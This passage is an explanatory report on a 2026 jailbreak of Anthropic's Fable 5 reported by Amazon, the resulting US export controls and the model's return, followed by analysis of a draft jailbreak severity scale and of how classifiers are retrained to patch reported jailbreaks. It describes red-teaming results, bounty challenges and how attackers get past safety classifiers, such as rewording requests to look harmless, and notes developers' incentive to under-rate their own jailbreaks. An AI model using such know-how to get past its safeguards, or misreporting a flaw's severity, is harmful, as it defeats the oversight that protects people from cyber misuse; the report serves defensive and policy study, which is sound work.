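On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day, but also said he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

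Axios gives a different account of how the warning arrived, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share its report. It adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Those companies' findings are not public. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, so the calls may have been about Amazon's finding or about matters that nobody raised with Anthropic.

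Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that it required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to a foreign person. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order applied to foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

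The order did not bar US citizens from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access at about 10 p.m. The jailbreak had unblocked only one kind of request, but the shutdown ended all use of Fable 5, including for chemistry homework and legal drafting. Anthropic's other models remained available, including Opus 4.8, which the company said could find the same flaws.

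The order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had lifted that version's cyber safeguards for its partners, so they could get this kind of help without a jailbreak. The inclusion of Mythos 5 suggests that officials were worried about the model itself and who could access it, as well as about the gap in Fable 5's safeguards.

### How much warning Anthropic received

Accounts of what happened that Friday contradict each other, and most come from unnamed people. The main exceptions are Anthropic's statement that evening and a post on X that weekend by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI.

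| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Account from Anthropic or people close to it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model | At 1 p.m. the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios |
| Response to the first concerns | The company brushed them off | The first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down | Fox Business |
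| Willingness to act | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything | Nolan and Fox Business |
| Reaching Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | The company claimed he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes | Fox Business |

Some of these statements are compatible. Anthropic could have refused to withdraw the model but been willing to repair it. Officials who had been asking for a pause since the morning could have seen the 90 minutes as a final deadline, while the company could have seen that period as the first time anyone had mentioned national security. A demand to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model also left little choice, because a developer could hardly train and test a new classifier in an afternoon.

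The best-documented complaint is the lack of detail. Anthropic said that evening that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. But Anthropic already had Amazon's report on the jailbreak, which it believed was the basis for the order, and had asked Moussouris to review it. That outside review is some evidence that Anthropic took the report seriously, though it disagreed about the danger.

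A senior administration official told Fox Business that the company's response was "recklessness". Nolan reports that White House officials told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly, and accused Anthropic of putting continued sales of a consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

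### The jailbreak or the model behind it

Much of the dispute arose because the two sides were assessing different things. Anthropic examined the answers the jailbreak had produced and found them harmless. Officials were concerned about the model behind the safeguards, which Anthropic itself had described as too dangerous for general release, because someone had got past those safeguards within days. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos. On that view, it mattered little that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, since jailbreaking it would not unlock comparable capabilities.

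This is a reasonable concern when nobody knows how far a jailbreak extends. If there is even a small chance that a technique bypasses all of a model's safeguards, a short pause may be justified. The argument weakens as evidence against that possibility accumulates, and thousands of hours of testing had already found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A pause while experts tried to extend Amazon's technique would have suited the uncertainty better than controls with no end date.

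Officials also gave other reasons for the order, which fixing Fable 5 could not have addressed. On the day of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that assessing those risks was the job of the department's AI testing centre, CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the updated safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is compatible with a narrow gap in the safeguards, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the jailbreak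 opened the full model.

The government had also been losing trust in Anthropic over who could use its earlier model, Mythos. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

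*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report does not identify the group or explain how it might have gained access. Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

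Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the suspension. Dean Ball, a former policy adviser in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. The public evidence doesn't settle that question, but it suggests that Amazon's report triggered a decision some officials already favoured.

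### The security experts' objections

Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, created the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She concluded that the behaviour in Amazon's report was not a bypass, because defenders routinely need a model to repair flaws, explain the repairs and write tests for them. In her view, Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and any attempt would make the model less useful for defence.

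Moussouris also expected the controls on Fable 5 to harm defensive work, as earlier export rules had, while leaving attackers free to use foreign and open-weight models. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Moussouris was part of the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text to exempt defensive work.

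Her prediction about a fix was only partly right. By the end of June, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests, the kind of side effect she had warned about.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The letter had more than 40 signatures by the evening of June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included Joe Levy, the chief executive of the security company Sophos, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous when rivals were advancing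 quickly, and that several other models could review code in the same way.

The letter is good evidence of how much security professionals valued the models, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The signatories also overstated their case by calling Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model, and its exploit tests support that, at least in comparison with Opus 4.8. The claim that Amazon's technique did not unlock those abilities is much easier to defend.

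Moussouris's involvement may have made the dispute worse. Fortune relayed an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" (Kahn, 2026). No independent body existed to grade the jailbreak, so Anthropic had to choose its own reviewer, and officials could dismiss her conclusions as partisan.

Lawyers had separate objections. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI services, and courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech. The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said that the procedure did not require them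 to.

### The return of the two models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks were at an impasse by Tuesday. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which Anthropic had already said were probably impossible. On June 18, Politico reported a more achievable plan, under which the two sides would restore access and develop a way to judge when future jailbreaks were dangerous.

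Mythos 5 came back first. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies to use it, writing that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The controls still applied to everyone else, and Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in the letter.

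The version with fewer cyber safeguards therefore returned before the heavily guarded one. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted classifiers. Restoring that version first did little to help the ordinary programmers and small security teams who had used Fable 5 but were not on the list.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in that model, and OpenAI worked to fix them before the wider release in July. Fable 5 had gone offline over a narrow jailbreak. No published rule explains why the two models were treated differently, though the reasons may include their capabilities, the timing of the discoveries or the two companies' relations with the government.

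Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to search actively for security risks and deal with those it found, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 full days offline. Access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's other partners, including those abroad, was to follow in coordination with the government.

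For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic committed to giving designated government partners expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and to assigning technical staff to work with the evaluators. Besides reporting significant jailbreaks, it will show officials its reports on malicious use before publishing them. It also promised substantial computing power for government testing and research, dedicated teams for joint work on AI security, and help developing a voluntary industry-wide standard.

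Early access to the safeguards could prevent a repeat of June's events, because officials could try a jailbreak themselves instead of hearing about it second-hand. But US government testers had already helped red-team Fable 5, and the Commerce Department still acted within a day of Jassy's call. The published commitments also don't specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may demand a withdrawal, or how long a developer has to fix it first. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

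## How the severity of a jailbreak is judged

The Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (June 2026) reported that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks. Readers could not tell from this whether the jailbreak had produced a working attack or only information found in a textbook.

The word "jailbroken" covers both, so an official deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know what the technique unlocked, who would gain from it, and how easily they could obtain and use it.

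Anthropic outlined criteria for judging the severity of a jailbreak on June 30, the day the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, and published a fuller draft within days. Anthropic calls the draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale and presents it as an early version that it expects to change. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, CVSS has been the standard way to describe the severity of flaws for nearly two decades.

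### What the jailbreak unlocks

Anthropic published the scale together with a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. The list sorts requests into four categories, and a jailbreak matters much more if it works on requests in the upper rows of this table.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
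| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malicious software | Allow, with any blocks probably false positives |

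Most of this work is dual use. Anthropic notes that defenders regularly do some of the things it prohibits, and that a legitimate break-in test differs from a crime only in who does it and with whose permission.

Finding software flaws appears in two rows. It counts as high-risk or low-risk depending on what other models can do, so Anthropic has to compare Fable 5 with competing models before it can say what the safeguards should block. A jailbreak that unlocks only low-risk work stays within the safety margin, and Anthropic says it isn't highly concerned about such jailbreaks.

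### The four axes and five levels

The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools already do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
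| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

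Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A technique might take a week of delicate prompting but then get the model to find flaws that a professional hacker would have missed. It would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. A one-line prompt that produces a beginner's tutorial would score low for capability gain and high for ease of weaponization.

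Severity also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model produces twenty candidate attacks and only two work, the attacker needs to know which two. Anthropic rates the capability gain lower in such cases, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (a long-known way of attacking databases)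 taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or widely known it is. This rule makes sense because a technique that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm when more people learn it. A zero on any other axis adds nothing to the total, but the scoring continues.

The provisional level is a floor. Graders can raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons for raising it:

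- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to block the technique soon.
- The technique combines with other unrepaired findings into something materially worse.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate how the baseline affects a jailbreak's rating. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a critical flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to record their activity. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw, and rates the jailbreak at different dates.

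Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell in December 2021. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so its capability gain is high. If the technique found only that flaw, its breadth would be zero, and the total score might understate the danger. But Anthropic counts a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the severity level.

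Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, and the rating changed only because other tools can now detect the flaw.

That took years for Log4Shell, but it can now happen in months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that by late September GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques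 all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues were publishing for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

A jailbreak that got such an attack out of Fable 5 would therefore deserve a lower score for capability gain in October than in June, even though the attack would harm a hospital just as much. One developer's weak safeguards also make every other developer's failures look less serious.

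The argument for a moving baseline is that the scale rates what one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. If an attacker can download GLM-5.3 and get the same output, blocking that output on Fable 5 does little to stop the attack and takes a useful tool away from defenders. Anthropic applies this reasoning to flaws that many models can find, and considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix them too.

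The CJS scale rates a jailbreak against what malicious actors can already do with other tools. This makes it useful for deciding which jailbreaks to repair first, but a falling rating is not evidence that people are safer. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased what malicious actors can do, and that increase would lower the ratings of jailbreaks on other models. Governments also need to track what malicious actors can already do, which the scale does not measure. Each rating needs a date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison, so that others can tell when it is out of date.

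Graders measure a jailbreak's uplift against a baseline of tools that attackers already have. In a report on risk thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from common industry practices. One difficulty is whether to include other models that people have jailbroken. Attackers can use those models, so leaving them out would exaggerate the uplift. But the same jailbreak often works on several companies' products. If each company compared its own jailbroken model with its competitors' jailbroken models, all of them could score the technique's uplift as zero, and none would have a reason to fix it. Graders could avoid this by comparing the jailbreak with a world in which that technique works on no model.

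### Adding unlike quantities

The four axes measure very different things, so adding their scores may not make sense. Suppose all four ran from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and a grader had to compare two hypothetical jailbreaks.

| Axis | Secret expert technique | Public beginner's trick |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 4 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | 0 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
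| Total | 8 | 9 |

A secret technique gives experts major help with almost any kind of attack, but it is difficult to use and only one trusted researcher knows it. A trick that everyone knows gives slight help with a single vulnerability. The trick gets the higher total severity score, which most people would probably find odd.

There is a mathematical case for adding. Risk is roughly a product: the harm from each attack, multiplied by the number of things an attacker can target and the number of people able to attack. If one extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same factor k, then

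risk = constant × k^(capability gain) × k^(breadth) × k^(ease) × k^(discoverability) = constant × k^(total score)

Adding the scores is then the correct way to combine them, and it fits Anthropic's intention that each level be several times more serious than the last. The ranking in the table might even be right for the coming week, since thousands of people could use the trick and only one person has the secret technique. If it leaked, its discoverability score would rise to 4 and its total to 12, far above the trick's.

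The result then depends on whether a point is worth the same on every axis. With k = 3, the secret technique's three extra points for capability gain make it 27 times as harmful, all else being equal, while the trick's four extra points for discoverability make it 81 times as risky. For attacks that could shut down a power grid, a factor of 27 may be much too low. The option of raising a level helps in individual cases like this, but only if someone notices that the total is wrong.

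The designers of CVSS used a different method for version 4.0, the latest version. According to its user guide, reproduced by CISO2CISO (2023), they sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups. Experts compared examples from the groups, and the designers used the comparisons to rank the groups by severity. Experts also helped to set the boundaries between severity levels. Because the ranking came from judgements about whole cases, it did not depend on a point on one measure being equal to a point on another.

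A jailbreak scale could use the same approach with much less work. Four axes with five scores each give 625 combinations, and 125 of those need no ranking because they have zero capability gain. Experts could compare a sample of the other 500 to test whether adding the scores puts them in a sensible order. An advantage of addition is that anyone can check it by hand, which matters when a company and a government are arguing under a deadline.

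#### Severity without context

Even a well-ordered scale can mislead people about what to fix first. Resilient Cyber reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a decision method that takes more account of circumstances. A CVSS score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is reachable from outside. The newsletter also cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

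Jailbreaks raise the same problem, because one technique might work on both a customer service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's servers, with very different consequences. The four axes do not cover what a particular business has connected to the model, and Resilient Cyber expects most organisations won't do the extra work of adding those details.

Anthropic designed the scale mainly so that developers and governments could discuss a jailbreak in consistent terms, and a rating that doesn't depend on any one customer helps with that. A more serious omission is that none of the axes covers evidence of actual misuse. The developer of a hosted model can search its own records for a reported technique, which the maker of an ordinary program usually can't do. A grader could still raise the level because of what the search finds, since Anthropic's list of reasons for doing so is open-ended.

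### Developers grading their own models

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and gain from low ratings. The floor in Anthropic's draft limits one kind of bias, because nobody can lower a level once the grader has added up the scores. But the grader chooses those scores, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. A developer that wanted to dismiss a report would only need to argue successfully that other tools could have done the same. This was also the central disagreement over Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic itself ran the comparison with other models.

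A jailbreak can score zero on discoverability because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, which gives developers an incentive to hold ratings down by requiring researchers to stay silent. A technique is less dangerous while it stays secret, but someone else may find it independently. The draft also gives a full score to techniques that are very easy to find, so a simple technique known only to one discreet researcher could qualify for either score. Graders would be more consistent if they scored how hard the technique is to find and recorded separately who already knows it.

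Developers have information that outsiders lack. They can see what the classifiers blocked, search past traffic for the technique, and compare the jailbroken answers with those of a version without safeguards. It would be sensible for the developer to grade first and publish its reasons, and for an outsider to then repeat the grading from the same evidence. Even without an independent grader, a written scale helps narrow disputes. If both sides agree on a jailbreak's breadth and ease of use, they can focus on capability gain, which in cybersecurity they can test by giving the same task to other models.

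The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will have trouble winning trust. It would prefer that the scale be maintained by a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, with founding members from US government agencies and the AI industry, including Anthropic. The newsletter's author is also a founding member, and so has an interest in the project. The author worries more that every developer and regulator will invent a different scale, as happened with software flaws before CVSS.

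In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Anthropic's draft has close counterparts to all three criteria. If the Forum's members adopted one system, a researcher whose jailbreak worked on both Claude and ChatGPT could expect two ratings on the same scale. This would remove much of the fragmentation, but the objection about ownership would still apply because the Forum is an industry body.

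### Whether the approach works for biology

Anthropic's scale covers only cyber jailbreaks. Extending it to biology would be difficult mainly because capability gain, the axis that can end the scoring, is much harder to measure there.

To measure it for a cyber jailbreak, a tester can give the same task to several models and see whether the resulting code works. Nobody can safely test whether a model's advice leads to a biological weapon. Researchers have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills. In a report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a trial in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps, some with access to a model and some without. The measure is then

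uplift = share who succeed with the model − share who succeed without it

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Most evidence on what AI models can do in biology comes from written questions, whereas this trial tested practical work. The result suggests that a model's good score on a biology exam may overstate how much it helps a beginner in the laboratory.

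The trial doesn't establish that the capability gain was zero, which would make every biology jailbreak of a mid-2025 model CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. Suppose Hong and colleagues had divided the participants evenly, and 10% of those without AI had succeeded. If AI had doubled the true success rate to 20%, a trial of this size would still have missed the difference more often than not. The true rate with AI would have had to be about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, which would matter for a weapon capable of killing very large numbers of people.

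The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists or the models of December 2026, which are far more capable. A laboratory trial takes months to organise and analyse, so developers have usually released newer models by the time its results appear. By contrast, Anthropic took less than three weeks after Amazon's report to compare Fable 5 with other models.

Faster methods exist, such as asking experts to grade written plans or comparing a jailbroken model's answers with those of a version without safeguards. They can show whether the information is accurate, but not whether a novice could act on it. Graders could still use these methods with a biology scale if the rule about zero changed. They would stop at zero only when the evidence ruled out a meaningful gain, and would otherwise assume that accurate answers help. This would overrate some harmless jailbreaks and lead developers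 to spend time on unnecessary repairs, which is reasonable if the alternative is to dismiss a dangerous one.

The draft's emphasis on experts would also need to change. Jailbreaks that produce expert-level output or speed up experts get its highest score for capability gain, and those that help only novices score lower. But in biology, developers' own safety frameworks often single out help for people with basic technical backgrounds, because it could greatly increase the number of people able to make a weapon.

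The other axes need less change. Breadth may matter even more in biology, since making a weapon takes many steps and a jailbreak that answers one question leaves the rest unsolved. Discoverability works the same way for any subject. Ease of weaponization is harder to apply, because an attack can take months of laboratory work after the model gives its answer. If graders counted that work, almost every biology jailbreak would score low on this axis, so they would do better to count only the effort of getting the answer and treat the laboratory work as part of capability gain.

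## How a reported jailbreak is patched

A severity rating helps a developer decide how quickly to act. Anthropic has said it will start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using against power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Other reports go through a slower process, in which the developer trains its filters to detect the technique and checks how many harmless requests the change would block.

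### From a report to a new classifier

The developer first has to reproduce the jailbreak, partly because the cause may not be what the report suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a report from an Anthropic bounty that seemed to show a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answer, but up to 128 more tokens got through because of a fault in the surrounding software that retraining the classifier would not have fixed.

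The next step is to test how widely the technique works by trying it on other requests and comparing the answers with those from a version of the model without safeguards. Success on several requests doesn't guarantee success on the next. In a public challenge that Anthropic held in February 2025, people who had obtained seven of eight forbidden answers needed at least three more hours to get the last one, according to the company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Anthropic published the report when it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it sold with its stronger protections against biological weapons.

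Anthropic chooses a repair based on whether the jailbreak is public, how good and how general its answers are, and how much work each repair would take and how it would affect legitimate users. The company can often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days. If the jailbreak exposes a weakness in the design of the safeguards, a new defence may take weeks or months.

A classifier trained on one reported prompt might learn only that prompt's wording, so developers have a language model write many variations that apply the same technique to other harmful requests. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on six known types of jailbreak. They generated 1,000 variations of each type and retrained a classifier on them, together with harmless requests. When they started from a single example of each type, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of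 the same types by an average of 99.6%. Generating more variations helped much more than using a more capable model to write them.

Anthropic ran a similar test on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, sorted by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. Training therefore accounts for very little of the usual 1 to 10 days. Both halves came from the same testing programme, so many of their prompts probably used similar ideas, which would have made the test easier.

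The retraining also produced more false positives. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the classifier had probably started blocking more general biology, and that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would reduce the problem.

After releasing a patch, the developer has to watch for new jailbreaks and for harmless requests that the patch blocks. Anthropic does some of this with offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards and can take longer than a filter that has to keep up with a live answer. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company works with outside firms that look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

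In May 2025 Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. As long as repairs are much quicker than discoveries, that share is roughly

share of days exposed ≈ days to notice and repair a jailbreak ÷ days between new public jailbreaks

If a developer takes five days to notice and repair each jailbreak, the model is exposed no more than one day in ten only if new jailbreaks appear at least 50 days apart. If one appeared every week, the model would be exposed five days in seven. The estimate leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves, which the developer may not know it needs to repair.

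### Where the fix can go

Besides putting a fix in a classifier, a developer can change the model's standing instructions, train the model itself, or act against the accounts that use the technique.

| Place | Speed | What it can reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Fast, since the developer only edits text | Techniques that still leave the model following its instructions | More caution in unrelated conversations |
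| Classifier | Often 1 to 10 days | Requests and answers that resemble its training examples | False positives and extra computing |
| Model training | Usually slower, since the developer has to test the whole model again | The model's own responses, even where no filter is running | Changes to unrelated behaviour, and later training may undo the fix |
| Account rules | Fast once the developer has identified an account | Any technique used from that account | Legitimate researchers may lose access, and attackers can open new accounts |

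Peng and colleagues compared five quick fixes on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The fixes included blocking requests that matched certain text patterns, adding protective text to each request, and retraining a filter. The retrained filter worked best against both repeats and altered versions of the reported jailbreaks, and it added the fewest refusals of harmless requests. Pattern matching also worked well against repeats but lost much more of its effect when attackers altered the technique. All three models are now old, so the comparison is more useful for choosing a kind of fix than for predicting how well it will work today.

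Sharma and colleagues tested refusal training and classifiers on a sample of prompts from their own red-teaming. About 16% of the prompts succeeded on a model with no safeguards and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced the figure to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Testers had written the prompts to get past classifiers, often by rewording a question until it looked harmless. That probably explains why so few succeeded even on the unguarded model, and why refusal training made little difference. The comparison still supports making most fixes in the classifiers, which a developer can also replace without changing the model's other abilities.

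### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic builds its main classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which summarizes the work by Sharma and colleagues, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safeguards writes many requests and answers for each kind of content. Other programs translate and rephrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on this material and on a separate set of harmless requests.

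The rules make the system quicker to patch. If testers find a harmful subject that the classifier misses, Anthropic can add a rule and generate new examples. If the classifier blocks too much, the company can describe permitted content more precisely. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops it as soon as the score passes a set limit, so a user may see the beginning of a blocked answer.

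Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered CBRN weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. Over two months, these testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They submitted 113 reports, but no jailbreak produced all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

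The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused about 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that could be due to chance. It also raised computing costs by 23.7%. When the researchers applied the same method to the prototype's CBRN rules, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so nearly all of the fall from 44% came from the better method rather than from covering only chemical weapons.

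Those results came from automated tests. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons, in a week-long challenge with eight questions. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. It took each of them an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

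An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage real attackers lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and patched what it found. The unpatched classifiers lasted five days against hundreds of attackers, which is within the time Anthropic often needs for a repair.

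### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed a weakness in the original design that more training examples alone might not fix. Separate classifiers checked requests and answers, but some answers look harmful only when read with the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer in the context of the request.

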